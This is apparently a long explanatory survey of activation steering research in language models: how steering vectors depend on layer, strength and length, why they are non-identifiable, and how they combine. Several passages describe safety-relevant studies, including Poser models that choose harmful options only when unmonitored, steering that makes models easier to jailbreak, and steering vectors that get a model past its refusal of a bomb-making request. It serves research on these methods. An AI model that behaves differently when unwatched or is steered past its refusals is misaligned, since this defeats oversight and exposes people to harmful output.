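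These correlations are for averages, since each of the 725 values is a mean over 100 random sequences of examples and questions. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than raw data. The formula uses one number, a, for the whole persona, so it assumes that the vector shifts every question equally. The averages could follow a smooth curve even if a third of the questions moved the wrong way, as many did in the tests by Braun and colleagues. The persona's answer was "Yes" for only half of the questions, so any bias towards "Yes" in the vector would largely cancel out. Many of the values also lie close to 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit.

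### Searching for a layer and a strength

F contains more or fewer steps depending on the layer, so the gradient and the extracted vector also differ between layers. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked at one or a few layers and had no clear effect at the others. Within each model, the best layer was the same for all personas: layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

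If good settings are this rare, steering may sometimes fail because the tests didn't find one. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful single vector often exists but that tests with a fixed layer and strength miss it. They made vectors for 20 concepts, from humour to constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, a search program tried 50 combinations of layer and strength. A judge model rated the steered replies from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the average of the two ratings was the setting's utility.

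Some concepts had many neighbouring settings that worked about equally well. For others, a small change in layer or strength lowered the utility sharply.

Robertson and colleagues shortened the search by first measuring, at each layer, how closely the activation differences at the last token of the prompt agreed in direction. They then searched only the 15 layers with the best agreement. The search took an average of 8.2 trials, instead of 13.7, to reach 95% of the best utility it found. The best utility hardly changed on average, but restricting the layers clearly lowered it in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

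This emphasis on the layer seems to conflict with Tan's results, where one layer in a given model was best for nearly all datasets. The difference may come from the tasks. Tan's group and Bigelow's group used questions with two possible answers, whereas Robertson's group steered free text towards much more varied concepts.

Robertson and colleagues also found that search has limits. They define a concept's granularity as the average cosine similarity between differences from the same question, divided by the average between all differences. If the similarity is 0.48 within questions and 0.40 overall, the granularity is 1.2. A high value means that the concept's direction changes from question to question, so a single vector can only approximate it. Concepts with higher granularity had a lower best utility (correlation −0.46) and took more trials (0.44), though granularity accounts for only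 about a fifth of the variation in each. For high-granularity concepts, steering remained worse than a plain instruction in the prompt even after a long search.

They also split the variation in direction by source. The question accounted for 42% of it, the wording of the contrasting instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Better instructions can therefore remove only part of the variation.

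The utility scores make steering look somewhat better than it is, because the program chose each setting on the same 100 questions that produced the reported utility. Coherence also makes up half of the score, so a fluent reply with no trace of the concept gets about 50. The study gives good reason to distrust tests at one fixed setting. But utility is an average over questions, so it doesn't show how much a good setting reduces the differences between prompts.

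### Vector length and activation length

A longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same strength, but it doesn't necessarily steer better. Bigelow and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts that already contained examples. These vectors were longer than the ordinary vector, but they had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length.

The length of the activation matters too. If the next layer receives the rescaled activation u = h/‖h‖, the first-order change in its input is

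λ (v − (u · v)u) / ‖h‖

Doubling the activation's length therefore halves the change. The component of v parallel to the activation has no first-order effect, because rescaling removes it.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe an activation by its length r and its cosine similarity c with the concept's direction. If one adds a vector of length α in that direction, the new similarity is

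c′ = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

Here are four made-up activations that each receive the same vector of length 10:

| Length before | Similarity before | Length after | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 22.4 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0 | 41.2 | 0.24 |
| 20 | −0.3 | 19.5 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 0.76 |

The resulting similarities range from 0.21 to 0.76, so adding the same vector makes the concept a much larger share of some tokens' activations than of others'.

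Aparin and Gaintseva studied truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear classifier detected these concepts about as well from an activation's direction as from the full activation, but its accuracy was close to chance from the length alone. They found that activation lengths varied much more between prompts in Gemma than in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen. Adding a vector at a fixed strength should therefore turn Gemma's activations by angles that vary more between prompts.

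The length of the activations affected how well the steered models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of bringing every token's activation to the same similarity with the concept. One adds as much of the vector as each token needs, which usually makes the activation longer. The other rotates the activation and keeps its length. Both give the same final direction, but at high similarities rotation did much more damage to general language ability and MMLU scores. At a similarity of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and changed success on the target concepts by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

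It's odd that length matters if the layers rescale their input. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has too little room for both a strong concept and the other information the model needs. Length may also matter because each layer adds its output to the activation at its actual length, so later layers change a longer activation proportionally less. But extra length didn't always help. When they added the same vector to every token, as CAA does, shrinking the results back to their original lengths changed the models' behavior little. They steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, so the effect of length may differ at other layers.

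### What happens at high strengths

Too much strength would spoil the text even if every layer after the steering point were linear. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model that turns each context directly into an activation and then into logits. In that model, the steered probability of a token z is proportional to

p(z) e^(λM(z))

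where p(z) is its unsteered probability and M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Suppose that M is 2 for "wonderful", 1 for "good" and 0 for all other tokens:

| Steering strength | "good" | "wonderful" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 2 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| 4 | 15% | 82% | 2% |
| 6 | 2% | 98% | under 1% |

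As steering strength increases, the probability of "good" rises at first, then falls because the probability of "wonderful" grows faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall this way, and they tested their predictions on eleven language models. At high strengths, only the tokens most typical of the concept remain likely, even where the sentence needs a comma or a verb.

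The peak also depends on the context. In the table, "good" peaks at a strength of about 2.2. If "wonderful" had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, the peak would be at about 3.4. This is one argument for choosing the strength separately for each prompt. The proof assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, which is not true of ordinary words.

Non-linear layers add a different problem, because training shaped them to work on the activations that text produces, and a large enough vector moves the activation far from those. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting damage separately from the intended effect. They took a positive and a negative answer to each prompt, such as a good and a bad restaurant review. They defined preference as the log-odds of the positive answer against the negative one, and utility as the log-odds that the model produces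 either answer. Utility should fall if the model starts to write nonsense or drifts off topic.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference changed almost linearly with steering strength near zero, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they trained changes to the model's weights and scaled those instead, so the trade-off isn't specific to added vectors.

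Xu and colleagues explain both curves by assuming that normal activations lie near a thin region of activation space, and that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. Formulas based on these assumptions fit the curves closely, but the researchers chose the mathematical form partly for convenience, and other explanations could produce similar curves. Their utility measure also falls if steering moves the model toward a third answer that is just as good.

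Correcting the activations gives more direct evidence. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that pulling steered activations back towards natural ones helps most at large steering strengths, as we would expect if distance from natural activations causes the damage. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering along the curved set of natural activations gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line.

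*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches none that any prompt could produce. The proof holds even at small steering strengths, so it also covers cases where steering works well. Leaving the set of natural activations therefore can't be harmful in itself. The harm must depend on how far the activation moves and in which direction.

At extreme strengths, the rescaled activation points almost entirely along v, and little of the prompt remains at that token. Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the persona's answer approached 50% at large strengths, even after many examples. The model may have become undecided on each question, or it may have given the same answer to every question, since "Yes" fits the persona in half of them. The strength at which their formula broke down differed between personas, so a limit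 that is safe for one behaviour may be too high for another.

### Long conversations

A model stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it produces later ones. If the software steers every token, the vector affects each new token both directly and through attention to the earlier steered tokens. The total effect can therefore grow over a conversation while λ stays the same.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) followed steered 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts. The share of CAA replies that were both fluent and on topic for the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got caught in repetition. The share fell less for the paper's own method, also a form of activation steering (93% to 80%), and for a written instruction at the start (91% to 71%). The paper tuned every method on the first turn alone, so CAA might have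 lasted longer at a lower strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that repetition scores rise with the length of any conversation, so a comparison with unsteered conversations is needed to tell how much of the repetition comes from steering.

Steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained method that steers every token, in conversations where the user asked for the concept only in the first turn. At the tenth turn, the method's overall score was 0.75, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary instruction. But from the second turn to the tenth, it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 in all ten turns, so the decline can be avoided.

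Adding the vector at fewer places may prevent the build-up. *VERS* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes at every token made the output incoherent within a few turns, and instead steers a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. The vector was meant to reduce expressions of doubt. It removed 99 to 100% of the paragraphs that a word-based rule classed as doubtful. The effect did not weaken up to the fiftieth paragraph, and the text became less repetitive as the answer went on. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, had no such effect. The test covered single long answers, in which the model continues its own text, not conversations in which a user keeps changing the subject.

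## What a working vector shows about the model's mechanism

When a steering vector changes the answer to a prompt, the change shows that adding the vector can cause the behaviour on that prompt, but not that the model uses the same direction to produce the behaviour without steering. If the model relies on one direction for a behaviour in every context, a vector along that direction should work on a wide range of prompts. A vector that gets the same result some other way may depend on details of the prompt where it worked.

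### Causing a behaviour and mediating it

Adding a steering vector tests whether an effect occurs when its cause is present, but not whether the effect would be missing without the cause. The philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence requires both. Mueller and colleagues start from this definition in their 2026 survey in *Computational Linguistics*, which uses causal mediation analysis to classify research on model internals. Causal mediation analysis looks for mediators by measuring indirect effects, the changes in output that follow when a researcher replaces a component's natural value.

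According to Mueller and colleagues, the replacement value is usually zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. Steering instead adds a fixed amount to the natural value.

The two kinds of experiment can give conflicting results. Suppose a model's score for an honest answer is m = 2h₁ + 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of its activation. The activation is (2, 0.1) on prompt A and (−2, 0.1) on prompt B, so m is 4.3 on A and −3.7 on B.

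| Experiment | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to the entry on prompt B | m rises by 6 | m rises by 9 |
| Give prompt A the entry's value from prompt B | m falls by 8 | m stays the same |

The second entry is the same on both prompts, so the first entry mediates all of the difference between the two answers. Even so, steering makes the second axis look like the better honesty direction.

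In the best-known claim of this kind, Andy Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Such a claim needs evidence from removing or replacing the component along that direction, as well as from adding to it.

Removal tests can also mislead, because a behaviour may survive the removal of a direction that the model had been using. Mueller and colleagues note that other attention heads sometimes compensate when researchers disable one, and that some parts of a model affect the output only after an earlier part has stopped working.

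*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* finds that mediation scores measured on single inputs vary so much that a component's causal effect isn't a fixed property of the component. A direction that mediates a behaviour on one prompt may therefore contribute little to it on another.

The mediator may not be the best place to steer. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that the places causal analysis identified were not the best places to edit a model.

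### Many vectors for one prompt

To first order, a vector changes a prompt's score by λ g(x) · v, where g(x) is the gradient. Now take a component n at right angles to the gradient, so that g(x) · n = 0. Then

g(x) · (v + n) = g(x) · v

and the vectors v and v + n have the same first-order effect on that prompt. On another prompt the gradient is usually different, and n may then help or hurt.

For example, suppose the gradient on prompt 1 is (1, 2), v = (1, 1), and n = (2, −1). The table shows the change in score per unit of strength.

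| Prompt | Gradient | v = (1, 1) | v + n = (3, 0) | v − n = (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | 5 |

A researcher who tests only prompt 1 at low strength can't tell the three vectors apart, even though the last two are 117 degrees apart. On prompt 2, one of those two works twice as well as v and the other has no effect. On prompt 3, v + n steers the model in the wrong direction.

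When each activation has 4,096 entries, the possible n for one prompt fill 4,095 dimensions. Each new prompt adds at most one condition, so 100 prompts still leave at least 3,996 dimensions. The existence of many equivalent vectors is an argument against a universal vector only if the gradient varies between prompts. If the gradient were the same on every prompt, adding prompts would not narrow the choice of n, but all the resulting vectors would work equally well on every prompt.

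### The formal claim and its tests

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are not identifiable for a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, gives the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength.

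Their argument covers the logits of all tokens instead of a single score. Each row of the Jacobian J(x) is the gradient of one vocabulary token's logit. To first order, steering changes the logits by λJ(x)v. If J(x)n = 0, adding n to v does not alter this change. All such vectors n form the null space of J(x). If the null space contains a nonzero vector, it contains infinitely many, so infinitely many other vectors have the same first-order effect on the logits as v.

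The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for local linearity, that the prompts vary enough to bring out differences in the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. These assumptions don't guarantee that J(x) has a null space. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions affect the logits very little, which would make the vectors only nearly equivalent.

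A bigger problem is that the proof treats the null space as if it didn't depend on the prompt. In the table above, n has no effect on prompt 1 but a large effect on the other two. The proof therefore establishes equivalence only near a single activation, while the definition requires the same outputs on every prompt.

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions along which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. If each prompt supplied one activation, no more than 199 dimensions could have shown any variation. More importantly, a direction can affect the output even if activations rarely vary along it. In the honesty example, the second entry doesn't vary at all, yet it has the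 larger effect. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same ones that have no effect on the output.

Their main experiment used five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they made a vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the steered outputs on 100 new prompts. They compared the scores with and without the random vector using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect.

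But this would probably happen even without a null space. A random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient of any one score, so it should hardly affect the trait.

In Qwen, adding a random vector as long as the steering vector v changed the logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering did. In Llama, it changed them by 54% to 84% as much. A vector from the null space would not have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the change was 27% to 53% smaller than the gap between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. Most of that difference follows from the lengths. Two unrelated vectors of equal length differ by about 1.41 times that length, so the ratio of the change to the gap would be about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama.

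So the experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Many vectors have about the same effect on a chosen trait, but they affect the rest of the output differently.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each vector with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarities were between −0.54 and 0.32, and d between the two steered outputs stayed below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the similarity was −0.54 and d was 0.19. Similar results from two partly opposed vectors are surprising, but d could also be small because neither vector changed the sentiment much.

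Most differences between v and v plus a random vector remained small on new topics and genres. The largest differences overall, with d at about 0.7, were for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute them to variance in the classifiers' scores, but this is doubtful because d divides by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores would normally make d smaller.

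Different ways of computing a vector from the same activations can give similar results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 between CAA vectors and the weights of a linear classifier in three of four cases, and 0.80 in the fourth. This shows that the two groups of activations differ in a stable way, but not that the model's output depends on that difference. In Qwen-3.5 9B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors made with different cues, though none of the vectors affected behaviour.

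Additional prompts can narrow the choice if their gradients differ, and so can additional output measures. Measuring 50 logits on each of 100 prompts gives 5,000 conditions on a vector with 4,096 entries. That could in principle determine the vector completely, but in practice many of the conditions would be almost the same. Replacing a component's value with its value from a prompt with the opposite answer gives a different kind of information, as the honesty example shows. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest adding constraints, such as requiring the vector to be sparse or to have the same effect in different settings, but they tested none of them.

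### Vectors fitted to a single example

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025), Dunefsky and Cohan found that some vectors fitted to a single prompt also work on others, even though many vectors fit any one prompt. Instead of averaging activations, they adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model becomes more likely to write a chosen text after the training prompt, less likely to write another text, or both.

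One experiment used a model from Poser, a collection that Joshua Clymer and colleagues built for studying deceptive behaviour. The model chooses harmful options in fictional scenarios, but only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it. Clymer's group had made a CAA vector from prompts on which such models behave well. Adding the vector brought out harmful choices, but so did subtracting it. Dunefsky and Cohan fitted vectors at layer 10, each to one prompt on which the model behaved well. Their best vector had these effects on the test prompts:

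| | Prompts with a benign choice before steering | Prompts with a harmful choice before steering |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 93.4% became harmful | 15.9% became benign |
| Subtracting the vector | 1.1% became harmful | 83.4% became benign |

The subtraction result is more informative, because subtracting the vector suppressed harmful choices that the model had made without steering. This comes closer to meeting the second half of Lewis's definition. It still doesn't prove that the model normally uses this direction, because a large enough subtraction can outweigh a cause without removing it. In the honesty example, subtracting 3 from the second entry on prompt A lowers m from 4.3 to −4.7, even though that entry mediates nothing. Adding the vector also had the opposite of the intended effect on almost one in six of the prompts with a harmful choice.

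Gradient descent may find widely useful vectors because, when the vector starts near zero, the first steps follow the gradient on the training prompt. The vector then works on another prompt to the extent that the two prompts' gradients point the same way, and it picks up little of any component that has no effect on the training prompt. If the search starts farther from zero, the final vector keeps more of its starting value.

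*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) gives an example from image-generation models. Two vectors, one trained from zero and the other from an average activation difference, reached the same gain, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33. The second vector stayed close to its starting point (similarity 0.97), but the part that training added had a similarity of 0.90 with the first vector. Each vector was trained with a single random seed.

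How well Dunefsky and Cohan's vectors carried over depended on the training example, and the figures above are for the best one. Vectors fitted to different examples also had very low cosine similarity. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alexander Turner had similarly found more than 800 orthogonal vectors for one behaviour. At later layers of the Poser model, one vector reversed the model's answer on every prompt. A test on a single benign prompt would not distinguish that vector from one for harmful behaviour.

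In another experiment, the vectors changed how the model worded a correction but didn't stop it from correcting itself. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model typically continues with "Just kidding!" and then gives the correct information. The fitted vectors removed phrases like "Just kidding!", which would count as success in a test that looked only for such phrases. But the model still switched to the correct information, now without warning. A CAA vector had the same effect. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model's ability to recover from a false statement doesn't depend on announcing that the statement was false.

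The effects of other vectors were too broad. Dunefsky and Cohan fitted some to make a model write insecure code, and these also made it give harmful answers to open-ended prompts unrelated to code.

### Changing only the intended property

Steering is specific if it changes the intended property and leaves the others alone. Adding a multiple of n can make a vector more specific. Suppose a second property has the gradient (1, 0) on prompt 1 of the earlier example. The vector v = (1, 1) raises that property by 1 per unit of strength, while v − n/2 = (0, 1.5) leaves it unchanged and still raises the target score by 3. But on a prompt where the second property's gradient is (1, 1), the new vector raises that property by 1.5. A vector can therefore be specific on every prompt a researcher checks and still have side effects on others.

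Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), found a failure of this sort. They divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related properties stay the same.
- Robust specificity means that those related properties also stay the same on unusual prompts, including attacks.

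Researchers steered models with up to 8 billion parameters. The goal was to reduce overrefusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, while preserving refusal of harmful requests. They tested five methods, including difference-in-means vectors and vectors trained on example answers.

Steering generally reduced overrefusal without much loss of general ability, and the models mostly still refused harmful requests. But they became clearly easier to jailbreak, so harmful requests succeeded more often when wrapped in a prompt designed to get around the model's training. This happened even when Goyal and Daumé designed the method to preserve justified refusals, usually by adding examples of them to the training data. One method instead made the steering vector orthogonal to the direction for justified refusal.

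A direction estimated from plainly worded harmful requests may not be the one that matters when the same requests appear inside a jailbreak. The results fit that explanation, though they come from comparing the models' answers, not the gradients.

Researchers rarely look for this kind of side effect. Goyal and Daumé reviewed the evaluations of twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included tests of fluency or general performance, two included tests of related properties, and none included tests of whether those related properties held up on unusual prompts.

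## Adding and averaging vectors for several concepts

Someone who wants a model to be brief, polite and honest can make a steering vector for each property and add all three. This works as intended only if each vector has the same effect with the others as it does alone. The idea that concepts combine by addition comes from earlier research on word embeddings.

### King − man + woman

The word embeddings of the early 2010s give each word one fixed vector, which a small network learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues describe how arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies:

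king − man + woman ≈ queen

Computing king − man + woman is the same as adding a steering vector, woman − man, to "king" at a strength of 1. If the same difference separates "uncle" from "aunt", adding the vector to "uncle" gives "aunt".

The success rate of such analogies depends a lot on the scoring. The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result, but researchers usually exclude the three input words. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them as answers for 14 kinds of analogy. The nearest word was then the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and the added word ("woman") in another 5%.

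When the input words were excluded as possible answers, adding the offset got about 60% of the analogies right, while taking the starting word's nearest neighbour got about 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone got 70%, and even moving in the opposite direction got 45%, because a plural usually lies close to its singular. Reversing the analogies should make no difference if the offsets are consistent, but accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. Part of that fall is unavoidable because many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all be the same.

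Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why the starting word wins so often. Let b be the starting word, b* the right answer and o the offset from the example pair, with all word vectors scaled to length 1. The right answer beats the starting word only if

o · (b* − b) > 1 − b · b*

The left side grows as the two offsets agree more, and the right side grows as the two words get farther apart. If the words in both pairs are equally similar, the condition holds exactly when the cosine similarity between the offsets is above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues measured similarities that were generally positive but small.

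Offsets between word pairs can be highly similar even if the embedding doesn't encode how the words in each pair are related. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offsets from France to Paris and from France to Beijing both resemble the offset from China to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of real pairs with those of shuffled pairs. They found that the real offsets were more parallel, and conclude that several popular embeddings do encode such relations, although the standard test measures them badly.

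A CAA-style average over country-capital pairs equals the difference between the mean for capitals and the mean for countries, so shuffling the capitals among the pairs would not change it. The vector can represent the general shift from countries to capitals, but it contains no information about which capital belongs to which country.

According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), the offset method becomes less accurate as the words in a pair become less similar, and other offset methods have the same problem.

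### Task vectors inside a language model

A word embedding gives "king" the same vector in a chess manual as in a history of England, and the analogy test (king − man + woman ≈ queen) only looks up the word nearest to the result. In a language model, the activation already reflects the surrounding text before the steering vector is added, and later layers process the sum.

The context can make the arithmetic work better. Given the prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", a model can infer that the task is to name capitals. Jack Merullo and colleagues had found that, for some factual questions like this, the model forms a vector for the task and adds it to its activation for "China", which gives "Beijing". Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that ordinary training can produce this mechanism in a simplified transformer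 with one attention layer. In their model of the data, a is the task vector and b is a detail of the particular word, at right angles to a. Apart from noise and other meanings of the words,

query = 0.1a ± b

answer = a ± b

With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), "China" could be (0.1, 1) and "Beijing" (1, 1). Adding the task vector a to "China" gives (1.1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with "Beijing" and 0.74 with "China", so the correct answer ranks above the input even when the input is kept as a candidate.

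But the assumptions nearly guarantee this success. The theory assumes that every answer differs from its query by 0.9a, so all offsets for a task are parallel. Real word embeddings only weakly approximate this. The theory also assumes that different tasks have orthogonal vectors and that each answer is a single token. Bu and colleagues say they don't offer the theory as a general explanation of how models handle complex facts.

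The theory predicts that a transformer trained on question-and-answer sentences learns a clean task vector, and that its error on new prompts can become arbitrarily small. A transformer trained on prompts made only of word pairs instead learns a hybrid of a and b, because the same details recur in the examples and the answers. In simulation, its error stayed at about 20%. So even where addition is the right operation, a vector can carry details of particular words that make the sum inaccurate.

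### Related concepts without a common direction

The analogy test and Bu's theory both concern parallel offsets, but a model can relate two groups of concepts without them. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, made steering vectors for 18 water words, such as "icy water" and "steam", and for 131 temperatures in Celsius. They subtracted one vector from another within each group. If "hotter" had the same direction in both groups, the offset from icy to boiling water would be parallel to the offset from 1 °C to 100 °C.

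In Gemma-2-2b-it, the average cosine similarity between steps among the water words and the matching temperature steps was only 0.07. But the angles between steps followed a similar pattern in both groups. Cowley and colleagues measured the angle between every two steps within each group and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels.

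Two groups can have exactly the same arrangement but no direction in common. The points (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) form the same triangle as (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), but every side of one triangle is perpendicular to every side of the other. A "hotter" vector from the first group would do nothing in the second unless it was first rotated, and the rotation would depend on the group.

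Cowley and colleagues found much the same for three metaphors, including argument as war, where "attack" matches "criticise" and "surrender" matches "concede". The vectors for matching steps had average similarities of 0.07 to 0.25, but the arrangements agreed more than expected by chance. At layer 10, the result for ideas as food was no longer statistically significant when they removed one pair whose vectors didn't steer. The pattern also appeared in two 32-billion-parameter models.

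The low similarities may be partly due to poor vectors. At layer 10, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5 out of 2 in a steering test, and random error in a vector pulls its similarity with others towards zero. Even within the water words, steps from colder to warmer had an average similarity of only 0.16. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses the shared arrangement.

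### The length of an average

When a researcher averages activation differences over examples of one concept, whatever the examples share survives at full length. Finished steering vectors may share nothing, and their average is then much shorter than any of them. For k orthogonal vectors of length a, all the cross terms in the squared length are zero, so

‖(v₁ + … + v_k) / k‖² = k a² / k² = a² / k

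and the mean has length a/√k. Its component along each original vector is only a/k. Eight vectors of length 20 have a mean of length 7.1, with 2.5 along each of them. Rescaling the mean to length 20 raises the component along each original direction to 7.1, still about a third of what each vector had alone. The plain sum keeps all 20 along each direction, but has length 57, which could easily be enough to ruin the text.

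Averaging shortens similar vectors less. If each pair of the eight vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.5, their mean has length 15. So an average of several vectors for the same concept can work at an ordinary strength, but an average of unrelated vectors needs rescaling.

The transformer in Bu's theory avoids this problem. Given a prompt that mixes several tasks, it takes a weighted average of their vectors, rescales the average to length 1, and adds it to the query. Someone who averages steering vectors has to rescale the average themselves.

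### More than 800 vectors for writing code

An experiment in Jacob G-W's *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) led to a dispute about the effect of vector length. The experiment began with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. An optimiser then searched repeatedly for new vectors that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to all the vectors already found. When the model was asked for bomb-making instructions, which it normally refuses to give, most of the first 800 or so vectors made it write code, such as a Python class named "Bomb". They had a similar effect on other prompts.

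If all these vectors mean "write code", their average should too. It didn't. The new vectors had lengths of up to about 20, which gives these figures for the averages:

| Vectors averaged | Length of the mean | Component along each vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 10 | code, a refusal or a mixture |
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | an answer to the harmful request, without code |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 | a refusal |

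A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the averaged coding vectors failed to make the model write code because they were too short. Even the single vectors that Jacob G-W tried at length 7 had no coding effect. When Jacob G-W multiplied the mean of n coding vectors by √n, which restores the original length, the model wrote code again, so the earlier failure didn't show that the vectors can't combine.

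Rescaling worked less well for three other behaviours. With the vectors for speaking as an alien species, the model kept the alien style but mostly lost the subject of the prompt. The vectors for science problems sometimes produced science problems and sometimes harmful answers, and the vectors for harmful answers sometimes produced stories.

Length explains why the averages failed, but not why so many orthogonal vectors work in the first place. One proposal was that a single true direction for code exists and that every vector has a small component along it. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1. With 800 vectors, the typical similarity is therefore at most 0.035, which leaves a component of 0.7 for a vector of length 20. That is possible if a very small push is enough. However, averaging doesn't shrink a component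 that all the vectors share. In terms of the gradient g,

g · mean(v_i) = mean(g · v_i)

so to first order the plain average, however short, has the same effect as the single vectors have on average. Since the plain average failed, the effect must depend on something non-linear.

Another commenter's measurements support this. Adding different coding vectors at layer 8 produced very similar activations at layer 16, even on a harmless prompt about feeding a cat, while adding random vectors did not. The layers in between can evidently turn many orthogonal additions into nearly the same result. The optimiser was searching for such additions, so the number it found is weak evidence of how many directions the model uses for code.

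An earlier experiment on LessWrong found that averaging helps. It tested several vectors meant to make GPT-2-XL write about weddings, with GPT-3 judging the completions. The best vectors worked on different prompts. Adding the top three, each at a third of the usual strength, gave a vector that scored higher overall than any of them and rarely did worse on a single prompt. This fits the arithmetic if the three vectors shared a good part of their direction, as vectors made from phrases about weddings probably do. However, the higher score partly reflected a flaw in the measure, which only checked whether weddings came up. The combined vector pushed the model toward weddings so strongly that a sentence about science turned abruptly to them.

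### When one concept moves another

Two concepts are entangled if they share directions, so that moving along one also moves along the other. Let p and q be vectors of length 1 for two such concepts. Subtracting some of q cancels the unwanted movement along q, but also undoes part of the movement along p. At a cosine similarity of 0.4, moving 5 units along p and none along q takes strengths of 5.95 for p and −2.38 for q. At a similarity of 0.75, the strengths become 11.4 and −8.6. The combined vector also gets longer, from 5 for orthogonal vectors to 5.5 and then 7.6, which brings it closer to the length at which the text gets worse.

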